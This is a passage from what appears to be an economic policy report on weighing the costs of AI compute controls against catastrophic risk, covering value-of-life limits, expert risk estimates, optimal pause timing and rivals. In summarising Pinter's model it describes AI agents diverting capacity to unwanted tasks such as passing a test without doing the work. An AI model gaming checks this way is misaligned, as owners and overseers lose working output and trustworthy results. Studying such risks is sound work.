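where W is the value of eliminating all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. Jones values a remaining life at about 120 years of average consumption by the time the risk arrives. Half of a 1 percent risk is therefore worth 0.6 years of GDP, and the left-hand side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, it would be 0.3, and no spending would be justified.

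These spending shares look too high given the value the paper places on a life, at least in the March 2025 draft. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP and lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. If a life is valued at 120 years of consumption, that reduction is worth about 0.4 years of GDP. The model appears to include ten years of spending in the reduction in risk but only one year of lower consumption in the cost. Including all ten years of lower consumption removes T from the condition and leaves 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so optimal spending at the baseline would be zero. The simulated averages would also fall sharply.

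The problem doesn't affect the simpler calculation of $100,000 a person for a 1 percent risk, which an assessor can use without Jones's guess about how well spending works.

### The most a control may cost

During the pandemic the United States paid for safety mainly by giving up output, and a compute control works the same way. The most it may cost is

risk without the control × share of the risk removed × value of a life × number of people.

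Suppose a control cuts the risk of death for each of the 340 million people in the United States from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $10,000 per person, or $3.4 trillion in total, which is about a tenth of a year's GDP. Spending 1 percent of GDP a year, the level that Jones finds is usually justified, is therefore worthwhile for a decade if it lowers the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.

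The limit applies to the control's total cost, including its immediate cost and the cost of delaying AI's benefits. A one-year delay would cost about $0.29 trillion if AI adds 1 percent to GDP over ten years, and $2.9 trillion if it adds 10 percent. The control in the example could be worthwhile in either case, though in the second only if its immediate cost were below $0.5 trillion. If AI were about to cause explosive growth, the control would cost far more than it was worth unless the risk were also much higher, which it probably would be.

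The value placed on a life matters less than the risk estimate. Using DOT's figure of $14.2 million would raise the limit to $4.8 trillion. If the catastrophe is ten years away, Jones values a 40-year-old's remaining life at $7.5 million, which lowers the limit to about $2.6 trillion.

None of these figures includes people not yet born. Jones tests a modest allowance for one future generation, which triples the value of avoiding extinction and would raise the limit to about $10 trillion. Arguments that count all possible future people lead to far larger sums. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, object that such arguments would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, so democratic governments cannot base policy on them. They conclude that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify preventing catastrophes. An assessor who wants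 to include future generations should therefore show their value on a separate line.

The limit in the example also leaves out everyone outside the United States. That is reasonable if the assessor counts only American costs, but an assessor who counts losses in Malaysia or China should also count the lives protected there.

Postponing a catastrophe is worth much less than preventing it. If a life worth $10 million has 40 years left, each year is worth $250,000. Delaying the entire 1 percent risk by a year, without reducing it, is then worth $2,500 a person, or $0.85 trillion in total. A delay is worth more if people use the time to make AI safer.

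### Where risk estimates come from

The best-known estimates come from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. One question asked for the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent.

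Individual experts have given similar or higher figures. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes estimates of 20 percent from the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and 10 to 25 percent from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, though both were speaking of catastrophe in general. Before a public discussion at Harvard, the audience's median answer was about 50 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). That figure is of little use to an assessor because people who attend such events are probably more worried than most.

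A forecasting tournament in 2022 produced much lower numbers. It brought together experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events over months or a few years. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* gives their estimates of the chance that AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people. The superforecasters put the chance at 0.03 percent by 2050 and 0.38 percent by 2100. The experts put it at 1.1 percent by 2050 and 3 percent by 2100.

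The tournament took place before the release of ChatGPT, and AI has since advanced much faster than many forecasters expected, which is a reason to doubt the lowest estimates. But superforecasters earned their records on short-term questions, and AI researchers are experts in building AI, not in forecasting its effects, so neither group has shown that it can predict this kind of event.

Kauk put the researchers' question to 241 language models, and the models' median answer was 10 percent. The middle 90 percent of the models gave answers between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, a much narrower range than the researchers'. This agreement adds little evidence. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18 percent of their explanations, and Kauk thinks they were probably repeating what people had already published.

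Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the questions. The survey question has no date, and it includes disempowerment, which might not kill anyone. The value of a statistical life covers only deaths, so using it with the survey's 5 percent treats permanent disempowerment as equal to death. Estimates of extinction, however, leave out smaller catastrophes. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 2.13 percent chance that AI would cause a disaster killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. Subtracting the 0.38 percent for extinction leaves about 1.75 percent for disasters that some people survive. If such a disaster killed only a tenth of people, the chance of one would add about 0.18 percentage points to each person's risk of death, nearly half as much as the chance of extinction adds.

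Forecasters also rarely state what safety rules they expect. Someone who answers 1 percent may assume that governments will step in. The risk without the control would then be higher than 1 percent.

No survey measures the share of the risk that a particular control removes, so an assessor has to calculate it from separate estimates. If half the risk comes from models that the control covers, and the control makes a disaster from those models 20 percent less likely, it removes 10 percent of the total risk. The table gives the acceptable cost for a population of 340 million, valuing each life at $10 million.

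| Risk without the control | 1 percent removed | 10 percent removed | 50 percent removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 percent (superforecasters, by 2050) | $0.01 trillion | $0.1 trillion | $0.5 trillion |
| 0.38 percent (superforecasters, by 2100) | $0.13 trillion | $1.3 trillion | $6.5 trillion |
| 1 percent (Jones's baseline) | $0.34 trillion | $3.4 trillion | $17 trillion |
| 5 percent (AI researchers' median) | $1.7 trillion | $17 trillion | $85 trillion |

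The largest figure is more than 8,000 times the smallest. Even at the lowest risk, a control that removed a tenth of that risk would be worth up to $100 billion, which is more than many narrow rules would cost.

The largest figures are too high because each additional dollar people give up hurts more than the last. In Jones's model, a lost dollar matters four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved. If everyone shared the cost equally over ten years, accounting for this would reduce the $85 trillion limit to about $59 trillion but would hardly change the $3.4 trillion figure.

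An assessor who is unsure which estimate to believe should average the probabilities, because the acceptable cost rises in proportion to the risk. Someone who thinks 0.1 percent and 5 percent are equally likely to be right should use 2.55 percent. The higher estimate accounts for nearly all of that result, so the assessor should check it most carefully.

### Why developers may use too much compute

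A company that builds AI has reasons to avoid a catastrophe, but it bears only a tiny part of the harm. Suppose some extra compute would earn a company $1 billion and raise the chance of a disaster that kills everyone by one in a million. At $10 million a life, the added risk costs each American $10, or $3.4 billion in total. If 10,000 people own and run the company, their share of that cost is $100,000. The company would buy the compute, even though society would lose a net $2.4 billion.

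Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, examines a related problem in a model of the whole economy. Firms install AI capacity and hand it to AI agents. An agent may divert some of the capacity to a task its owner did not want, such as passing a test without doing the work. Diversion also raises the probability of a common loss, which destroys part of the economy's output:

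q = 1 − e^(−kX),

where X is the total capacity diverted and k is how strongly diversion raises the risk.

Market prices partly limit diversion. When agents divert more, firms need fewer workers and wages fall, which makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable. Pinter assumes that agents value their firm's profit as well as the unwanted task, so they shift some capacity back to useful work. However, a greater chance of a common loss encourages more diversion, because it lowers expected profits but leaves the agents' reward for the unwanted task unchanged.

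With only one sector, firms can install too much AI capacity because each firm ignores how its own investment affects wages and the common risk. When all firms expand together, wages rise, agents divert more capacity and a loss becomes more likely. In Pinter's numerical example, firms choose a capacity of 1.00, but people would be best off at about 0.86. A small cut raises welfare, but cutting far below 0.86 lowers it. The 14 percent gap depends on numbers that Pinter chose for illustration. If the feedback from risk to diversion is strong enough, a small increase in capacity raises welfare instead.

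The conclusion can also change when there are two sectors. Suppose one makes software, the other makes devices, and final products need both. More AI capacity in the device sector makes software relatively scarce, so the price of software rises and agents in that sector do more useful work. In Pinter's example, agents divert 61 percent of capacity in the first sector and 0.25 percent in the second. Expanding the second sector slightly reduces total diversion and raises welfare. A small charge on capacity therefore helps if it applies to the first sector but does harm if it applies to the second. When customers can easily substitute one product for the other, expanding the second sector no longer reduces diversion.

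A government that knew which sector had the worse problem could aim the control there. If it didn't know, a small charge on all capacity would be a reasonable choice, since it raised welfare in all 27 variants of the example that Pinter tried.

Pinter also asked four language models for plausible values in the one-sector case. Their central answers implied that agents divert 1 to 7 percent of capacity and that the yearly chance of a common loss is 0.1 to 1.3 percent, which would make the problem small for now. These answers, like those Kauk got from models, are not measurements, and two of the models' more pessimistic scenarios implied a chance of loss above 65 percent.

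Adding an extra amount for this market failure after counting the lives a control protects would count the harm to others twice, because the acceptable cost already includes it. The model is more useful as a warning that a company can be willing to pay more for compute than the compute is worth to society.

### Protection that a control removes

Some of the compute that a control withdraws would have made people safer. Companies use AI to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers exploit them. If a control slows this work, the assessor has to subtract the lost protection from the harm avoided.

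Suppose the control that removes 0.1 percentage points of catastrophic risk also slows software repairs, which raises the chance of an equally deadly disaster by 0.02 points. The net reduction is 0.08 points, and the acceptable cost falls from $3.4 trillion to $2.7 trillion. If slower repairs also cause $20 billion a year of ordinary damage for five years, the acceptable cost falls by another $0.1 trillion. A small effect on the chance of catastrophe can matter more than a large amount of everyday damage.

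Attackers can use the same models to find flaws, so a control might reduce attacks by more than it weakens defence. Whether it does depends on who loses access. A rule that binds only companies that obey the law leaves criminals with whatever they can steal or rent elsewhere. A limit on frontier research affects the two sides more evenly, because defenders keep their current tools and both sides wait longer for better ones.

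The estimate of immediate cost may already include part of this protection. When a bank pays for AI to check its software, the lost surplus includes the bank's own gain in safety. It does not include the benefit to customers whose data would have been stolen, so only that benefit should be subtracted from the harm avoided.

A chip quota could also undo some of the reduction in risk by making safety experiments more expensive.

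### Emissions and other lesser harms

A control that leaves chips unbuilt or idle also saves electricity and so avoids some greenhouse gas emissions. OpenAI's compute, at 1.9 gigawatts, would use about 17 million megawatt-hours in a year. If each megawatt-hour caused 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the year's emissions would be about 6.7 million tonnes.

*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) estimates that a tonne emitted in 2025 does $84 of harm without AI, or $61 if AI raises growth modestly and helps people adapt to climate change. At those values, OpenAI's emissions would do $0.4 billion to $0.6 billion of harm a year, which is far too little to decide whether a large control is worthwhile.

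The indirect effect is larger, because a richer economy uses more energy. Ye and colleagues added AI to DICE, a standard model of the climate and the economy. If AI has about the same effect on growth as earlier information technology, it adds 0.1°C to global warming by 2100 under today's weak climate policies. If it causes a new industrial revolution, it adds 0.8°C. These results include AI's help in cutting emissions.

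Under weak policies, the climate damage offsets about a fifth of AI's economic gains in the modest case and a quarter in the other. With the best possible carbon tax, the offset falls to 3.6 percent and 1.1 percent, respectively. In the modest case, an assessor would subtract roughly $58 billion from the $290 billion cost of a year's delay under weak policies, or $11 billion with the tax. These figures are rough because the study compares growth paths over many decades, not short delays.

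A compute control is an expensive way to get this benefit. A carbon tax reduces emissions directly and leaves people free to use AI where its benefits exceed the harm from its pollution. Ye and colleagues find that strict climate policy makes more investment in AI worthwhile, because it protects the future economy from climate damage.

AI also helps people cope with warming, for example through better flood forecasts. In the modest case, this reduces the climate loss caused by AI's own growth from 2.73 percent of consumption to 1.59 percent. The one-fifth figure already includes this benefit, so an assessor who uses it should not subtract better flood forecasts again as a lost protective use.

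A control might also reduce cybercrime. Stolen money is partly a transfer from victims to criminals, so the cost to society as a whole is the damage, the repairs and the work that goes into attack and defence. However, a government may reasonably give criminals' gains no weight and count the full amount stolen.

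## Deciding how long a delay is worth

A control that delays AI by three months may be worth its cost even if one that delays it by three years is not. An assessor therefore has to compare the cost of each further month with the risk that month removes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made this comparison for superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person), measuring the loss from delay in years of life instead of GDP.

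### When launching raises life expectancy

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, medicine improves until everyone has the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a chance x of failure, launching raises life expectancy if

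(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. If success would give people only 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit is 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent.

The 97 percent limit is based on counting a year of life in the distant future the same as next year. Some of Bostrom's later models discount future years at 3 percent a year. At that rate, a remaining life of 40 years is worth about 18 years today and one of 1,400 years is worth about 33, so the limit falls to 44 percent.

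### How long to wait for safer AI

Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but people continue to die of other causes. Bostrom puts the number of deaths at 170,000 a day. In his timing model, the risk of a failed launch starts at p₀ and falls at a steady rate r, so after t years it is p₀e^(−rt). The yearly death rate is m₀ = 1/40 before launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. A person's expected years of remaining life are

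E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁.

The first part is the time people live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and the 1,400 years that success brings. E(t) is highest if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

At that point, another year of safety work would prevent no more deaths than the year's wait would cause. If the risk is already lower, the model favours launching at once. The formula gives these waits:

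| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 14 years |
| 5% | 32% | none | none | 8.8 years | 18 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years |
| 20% | 10% | none | 3.2 years | 7.3 years | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

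At higher risks, the longest waits come when safety research is moderately productive. Very productive research soon makes the risk so small that waiting longer gains little. When research achieves almost nothing, waiting leads to more deaths without making the launch much safer. If the risk is above 97 percent and never falls, the best choice in the model is never to launch.

Discounting at 3 percent lengthens the waits. With a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the wait grows from 8 months to 2.6 years. Expecting a much better quality of life after launch shortens the waits. The best launch date also differs between people, since someone who is old or seriously ill has less to lose from an early launch and may not survive a long wait.

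Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then test the system itself and use it to help with their work. In his more detailed model, progress is very rapid for weeks or months and fairly fast for about another year, after which returns diminish. The best plan is often to build such a system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. If researchers can run safety tests during the pause, its length should depend on the results.

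On these assumptions, a compute control that slows research today delays AI at the wrong time, because it extends the period in which researchers have only weaker systems to study. A pause that people come to see as pointless could also make them less willing to accept a later one. But the burst of safety progress is Bostrom's guess about research nobody has done yet, and a government that waits for the critical moment may not recognise it in time.

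### Objections to counting only people alive today

Bostrom mentions that the risk in his model could also stand for the share of humanity expected to die at launch. Critics have pointed out that the 97 percent rule would then approve of killing 97 percent of people so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years, which most people would find horrifying. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think a 97 percent chance of extinction is even worse, because the 3 percent who survived the killing could have descendants.

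He replied that the rule only shows when launching raises life expectancy, and that calling a 97 percent risk acceptable would be misleading. The simple model leaves out the distribution of gains and losses, and the possibility that people value each extra year less as their lives get longer. He also suggested that killing people chosen at random may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected number of deaths is the same.

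The reply fairly describes the simple model, but launching can also be optimal under the timing model when the risk is very large. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, the optimal launch date under that model comes when there is still a 32 percent chance that everyone dies.

The mathematician Olle Häggström makes a broader criticism in *Full speed ahead!* (2026). He argues that most people would reject even a 1 percent chance of being killed in exchange for living to 1,000. He thinks that at least a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he objects that Bostrom never mentions consent in his paper. Bostrom cautions that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

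Häggström is also troubled that the paper ignores future people, whose importance Bostrom had stressed for two decades. Bostrom acknowledges that he considers only existing people and leaves the wider question for later work. Häggström regards this as a way to avoid responsibility for the paper's apparent conclusion. Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction, because extinction would prevent an enormous number of future lives. By 2013 he was arguing that cutting that risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least 100 million lives.

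In the 2003 argument, if civilisation could last a billion years and every year mattered equally, a one-year delay would lose a billionth of its value. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would then justify a delay of 10 million years. In the 2026 model, a one-year delay has to lower the risk by up to 2.4 percentage points to be worthwhile, which is about 24 million times the reduction needed in the billion-year example.

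The choice of whose lives to count matters more than any uncertainty about safety research. Shulman and Thornley's objection to extreme sacrifices also applies to long delays, so an assessor should work out the best delay for people alive now, then show separately how counting future people changes the result.

### How much risk faster growth is worth

Bostrom's high limits come mostly from longer lives. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a paper that appeared in its final form in 2024, also considers the value of higher incomes. In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but brings a 1 percent chance of extinction for each year that people use it. They should continue as long as

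v < g/δ,

where v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly risk. In the United States v is about 6, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000. With the assumed numbers g/δ is 10, so using AI is worthwhile at first. As people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable to them, and eventually v reaches 10.

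How long people would keep using AI depends on how much they value extra income once they are already rich. Under *log utility*, every doubling of income is equally valuable. People would then use AI for 40 years, become 55 times as rich, and accept a 33 percent chance of extinction. Economists often assume that the value of extra income falls faster. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, people would stop after 4.5 years at a total risk of 4 percent, and with a coefficient of 3 the total risk would be 2 percent. If the yearly risk from AI were 2 percent instead of 1 percent, people would not use it at all, even under log utility.

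Jones calls the yearly risks "completely made up", and his second model doesn't need them. He uses it to find the largest one-time risk of extinction that people should accept in return for permanent 10 percent growth. He then adds the possibility that AI also halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| Risk aversion | Accepted risk if AI only raises growth | Accepted risk if AI also halves the death rate |
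|---|---|---|
| Almost the same as log utility | 35 percent | 57 percent |
| 2 | 4.9 percent | 29 percent |
| 3 | 1.9 percent | 26.5 percent |

With a coefficient of 2 or 3, there is a limit to how well off money can make anyone, so even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1 or 2.6 percent, respectively. The model puts no such limit on the benefit of longer life, which offsets the risk directly because avoiding death from cancer is worth as much to a person as avoiding death in an AI disaster.

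AI researchers' median estimate of the risk is 5 percent, close to the 4.9 percent that people with a coefficient of 2 would accept for growth alone. Whether such a gamble is worthwhile therefore depends mainly on whether AI would greatly extend life. Neither model includes safety research that lowers the risk over time, but Jones acknowledges that waiting for such research before using AI may be better.

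### What people learn by waiting

Waiting can also reveal how dangerous a technology is. Suppose a new AI system has a 90 percent chance of being safe. If it is safe, using it is worth $100 billion. If not, it does $500 billion of irreversible harm. Using it immediately is worth

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = $40 billion

on average. If a year of study would show whether the system is safe, people could wait and then use it only if it is. At a discount rate of 3 percent, that plan is worth 0.9 × 100/1.03, or about $87 billion. If the year would teach them nothing, waiting only reduces the $40 billion to $39 billion.

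The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study this kind of learning in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). As Jones summarises their result, it can be best to delay adopting a technology such as AI if some of its harm is irreversible.

Some dangers become visible only when people use a technology, a case Joshua Gans examined in 2025. Suppose that in the example, only a trial can show whether the system is safe. A one-year trial at a tenth of full scale has a 10 percent chance of doing $50 billion of harm, an expected loss of $5 billion. The plan is then worth about $82 billion, still twice as much as immediate full-scale use. But a small trial helps only if it limits the harm, and a system that could escape human control might do as much damage from one laboratory as it would in widespread use.

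Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine the two kinds of learning in *Technology Speed Limits*. In their model, a company decides how fast to expand a technology that nobody can later withdraw. The company may gain more than society does if the technology turns out well, or bear less of the harm if it turns out badly, and it may know more than the regulator. They find that the best rule is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may expand in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives.

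The speed limit needs no accompanying tax or subsidy. A company in the model is always at least as eager to expand as society would want, given the same information. If it goes slower than the limit, it has probably learned something worrying or expects to learn something useful, and society benefits from its caution too. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives society a better guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know how the company learns. Among the rules that match this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), considered only learning through use and recommended a fixed tax on risky research together with a quota on experiments.

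This supports compute controls that a regulator can revise over those with a fixed end date, but it does not establish how fast the regulator should let companies go. To set the limit, the regulator must first work out the path it would choose if it ran the company itself, which requires the same uncertain estimates of harm and benefit as any other assessment.

### When going faster lowers the risk

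Whether slower progress is safer depends partly on when the danger arises. The *hazard* is the chance that a disaster happens in a given month if it has not happened already. Some of the hazard comes from having a dangerous model in use, and it continues every month that people keep the model running. Each advance also adds risk, because a stronger model could behave in ways that nobody expected. Spreading the same advances over more months increases the total risk from use but doesn't change the total risk from the advances themselves.

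Suppose AI development consists of ten advances, each with a hazard of 1 percent, and that the models in use add 0.5 percent a month. At one advance a month, the total hazard is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15, and the probability of disaster is 1 − e^(−0.15), or 14 percent. At one advance every two months, the total is 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 and the probability is 18 percent. The slower path is safer only if the extra time lets safety researchers cut both hazards by more than a quarter.

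Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2026) argue that going faster lowers the total risk if safety research achieves little and each advance is equally dangerous at any speed, but can raise it if rapid advances are much more dangerous than gradual ones. Aschenbrenner had earlier suggested that a society may pass through a period in which it can build very dangerous technology but is not yet rich enough to spend much on safety, and that faster growth would shorten that period.

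*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a companion to the paper on compute allocation, applies the distinction to a frontier AI company. In the main scenario, AI takes 18 months to progress from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly all cognitive work. If nobody slows it down, the chance of catastrophe over that period is 75 percent. If safety research were useless, holding capability research to 7.7 percent of compute would extend the period to 30 months and raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

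Gan also works out when one more month of waiting is worthwhile. If the company afterwards continues along the same path, a month's pause lowers the total hazard by about

m × A − w,

where m is the share of later hazard that a month of safety research removes, A is the total hazard still to come, and w is the monthly hazard of the model already in use. At the start of the scenario, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is only 0.002, so a month's pause lowers the total hazard by 0.117. The gain shrinks as the models in use become more dangerous and less hazard lies ahead. After about 16 months, a pause makes things worse.

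Gan's scenario therefore favours an early pause, while Bostrom prefers a late one. They disagree mainly because Bostrom expects safety research to be much more productive once researchers have the strongest system. When Gan assumes that productivity triples over the 18 months and that half of the early safety knowledge becomes obsolete, the best time to start a 12-month pause moves from the beginning to month 9. Even then, the later pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 48 percentage points, only slightly more than the 45 from an immediate one. An assessor who can't tell which view is right therefore loses little in this scenario by choosing the earlier date.

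### Faster progress after a pause

Chipmakers may keep making chips during a pause in AI development, and researchers may keep finding better algorithms. When the pause ends, companies can use these chips and algorithms all at once. People who study AI policy call this unused capacity an *overhang*.

In Gan's scenario, compute keeps doubling every six months, so a company that pauses for 12 months at the start resumes with four times as much. At an elasticity of one half, this doubles its research speed. Development then takes about 11 months instead of 18, so the last milestone and its benefits arrive only 5 months late. However, the faster development also leaves less time to test each new model and adapt to it.

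A pause can reduce the risk despite the faster progress. Even if safety research is useless, the 12-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, because the company later spends less time with its most dangerous models. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the chance instead. These results assume that an advance is no more dangerous when it comes soon after the last one. Bostrom lists an overhang among the ways a pause could backfire, because a sudden jump in capabilities might be riskier than steady progress and people would have no experience with the intermediate models. In an extreme case, a pause might last until dangerous models can run on consumer hardware, which would make them nearly impossible to control.

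A ban on large training runs creates a large overhang if companies can keep buying chips for later runs. A limit on chip production prevents much of the hardware build-up, but algorithms can still improve. An assessor should therefore estimate both how much a control slows AI progress and how fast AI would advance after it ends.

### A risk ceiling and a deadline

A government might promise both to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling and to limit how late AI's benefits arrive. Gan asks whether it can keep both promises. The deadline allows every milestone to be at most 12 months late, roughly the time a rival would need to catch up. The ceiling is a total hazard of 0.049 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. The calculation has four steps:

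1. Without any safety research, the final model would have a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling.
2. Reducing the hazard by a factor of 57 means halving it about 5.8 times.
3. If the company used all its compute for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, so reaching the ceiling would take about 17.2 months.
4. Development takes 18 months at full speed and may be 12 months late, which leaves 30 months in total.

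Under the scenario's assumptions, the two promises look compatible, since 17.2 months is well under 30. But no policy can keep both if safety research is less than 57 percent (17.2/30) as productive as the scenario assumes.

Even if safety research is more than 57 percent as productive as assumed, the company might not be able to keep both promises, because it can't develop anything while all its compute goes to safety research. Gan tests a policy in which the company does only safety research for the first 12 months. Its compute quadruples during that year, so it can then repeat the original 18 months of development with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest for safety research. Under this policy, the company keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. If the figure is between 57 and 69 percent, Gan's results don't show whether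 any policy would work.

Customers bear much of the cost. The table compares that policy with the cheapest one of the same type that would work if safety research were as productive as assumed.

| | Productivity may be as low as 69 percent of the assumed level | Productivity is at least the assumed level |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research before development | 12 months | 7.5 months |
| Customer services lost over two years | all | 52 percent |
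| Customer services lost over five years | 13 percent | 4.1 percent |
| Remaining chance of catastrophe, at the lowest productivity allowed for | 8 percent | 8 percent |

In the first case customers receive nothing for 30 months. The five-year loss is only 13 percent because compute and model quality grow so fast that most of the five years' services come after those 30 months. That figure understates the loss to someone who needs the services in the next two years, so an assessment should state the period it covers. Good evidence about the productivity of safety research would be valuable, since it could reduce the five-year loss by more than two thirds.

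A ceiling on monthly risk can also allow a high total risk. A company that stayed exactly at this ceiling for 30 months would have a 77 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The policies in the table have a much lower total risk because their monthly risk is far below the ceiling most of the time. A government that wants to limit total risk should cap it directly, in addition to capping monthly risk.

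The numbers in this scenario are judgments. The AI Futures Project supplied the 18 months, the 75 percent chance of catastrophe and the 12-month deadline. Gan derived the productivity of safety research from the group's judgment that strict safety rules would lower that chance to 40 percent. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard. Starting from a 5 percent chance of catastrophe would leave the 57 and 69 percent thresholds unchanged, but only because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion to the risk.

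### A wait of 60 to 90 days

Dario Amodei has proposed a much shorter delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the risk of an AI disaster depends on how people build AI and is not fixed. His proposals for legislation include a waiting period before a company may use a new frontier model to help build the next one. According to Parekh, this wait would be 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day wait and is delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

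At the rates in Gan's scenario, a company that left its safety budget unchanged would remove 4 percent of the later hazard in 14 days, 16 percent in 60 and 22 percent in 90. If it moved all its compute to safety research, it would remove 10, 37 and 50 percent over the same periods. Even 90 days with all compute on safety research would achieve only about one halving of the hazard, and Gan's ceiling requires 5.8 halvings.

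A short wait also costs much less. The table shows how much a wait must lower each person's risk of death to be worthwhile. The first three rows use the earlier estimates of delay cost, a population of 340 million Americans, and a value of $10 million per life. The last row uses Bostrom's timing model without discounting. All four rows assume that the wait delays every benefit of AI by the full length of the wait.

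| Expected benefit of AI | Fall in risk needed for 60 days | Fall in risk needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| GDP 1 percent higher after ten years | 0.0014 percentage points | 0.0021 percentage points |
| GDP 10 percent higher after ten years | 0.014 | 0.021 |
| Growth of 30 percent a year for ten years, with less weight on gains to richer people | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Life expectancy of 1,400 years | 0.40 | 0.60 |

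If the risk of catastrophe is 1 percent, removing 16 to 22 percent of that risk lowers it by about 0.2 percentage points. This makes the wait easily worthwhile in the first two rows but not worthwhile in the last two. If the risk is 5 percent, the reduction is 0.8 to 1.1 points, which is enough to justify the wait in every row. But if safety research is only a tenth as productive as Gan assumes, the reduction from a 5 percent risk is only about 0.1 points, and the wait is not worthwhile in the last two rows.

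The real cost could be lower, because during the wait researchers could keep working with older models and the public might be able to use the new one. It could also be higher, because the wait would apply to each new model that is much stronger than the last. If four models in a row were each delayed by 75 days and development stopped during each wait, the last would arrive about ten months late, using up most of the 12 months that Gan's deadline allows.

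## Allowing for rivals who do not slow down

The calculations so far assume that every developer who could cause a catastrophe obeys the control. A control that binds only one company or country imposes costs there, but developers elsewhere may still cause a catastrophe.

Suppose three companies each have a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe this year, which makes the total chance 5.9 percent. A control that stops one of them lowers the total to 4.0 percent. If that company's customers and staff then move to the other two, which speed up and raise their risk to 2.5 percent each, the total is 4.9 percent. The control has then removed about a sixth of the original risk, while the stopped company has lost all its progress and may never regain its position.

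Between countries, the argument is mostly about the United States and China.

### How long the American lead would last

The AI Futures Project estimates the American lead in AI capabilities at about four to eight months. Dan Wang, in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, estimates it at six to nine months.

The AI Futures Project also estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped completely. That is longer than the lead of four to eight months because Chinese companies rely partly on distilling American models and using American algorithms, so slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones. If China took 12 months to make four to eight months of progress, it would be moving at between a third and two thirds of its present speed.

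These figures allow a rough estimate of how long a slowdown could last. If the lead is L months of progress at the present pace, China draws level after

L / (v − s)

months, where v is China's speed and s is American speed, both as shares of the present pace. The table assumes a six-month lead.

| American speed under the control | China's speed falls to half without American work to copy | China keeps its present speed |
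|---|---|---|
| 71 percent (half the research compute, at an elasticity of one half) | never | 21 months |
| 50 percent | never | 12 months |
| 25 percent | 24 months | 8 months |
| 0 | 12 months | 6 months |

Copying could narrow the gap sooner than the middle column indicates, but it can't put China ahead of the models it copies. If China depends heavily on copying, the United States would keep its lead despite a moderate slowdown.

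It is uncertain how much rivals' progress depends on copying American models. The essay *America First* also argues that limits on American companies alone might slow the whole field, but it calls this speculation and notes that Chinese developers invented several techniques now central to American models. Its author would like someone to measure how much of each foreign model derives from public American ones. Until someone does, an assessor should use both columns.

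### Whether a compute advantage makes slowing affordable

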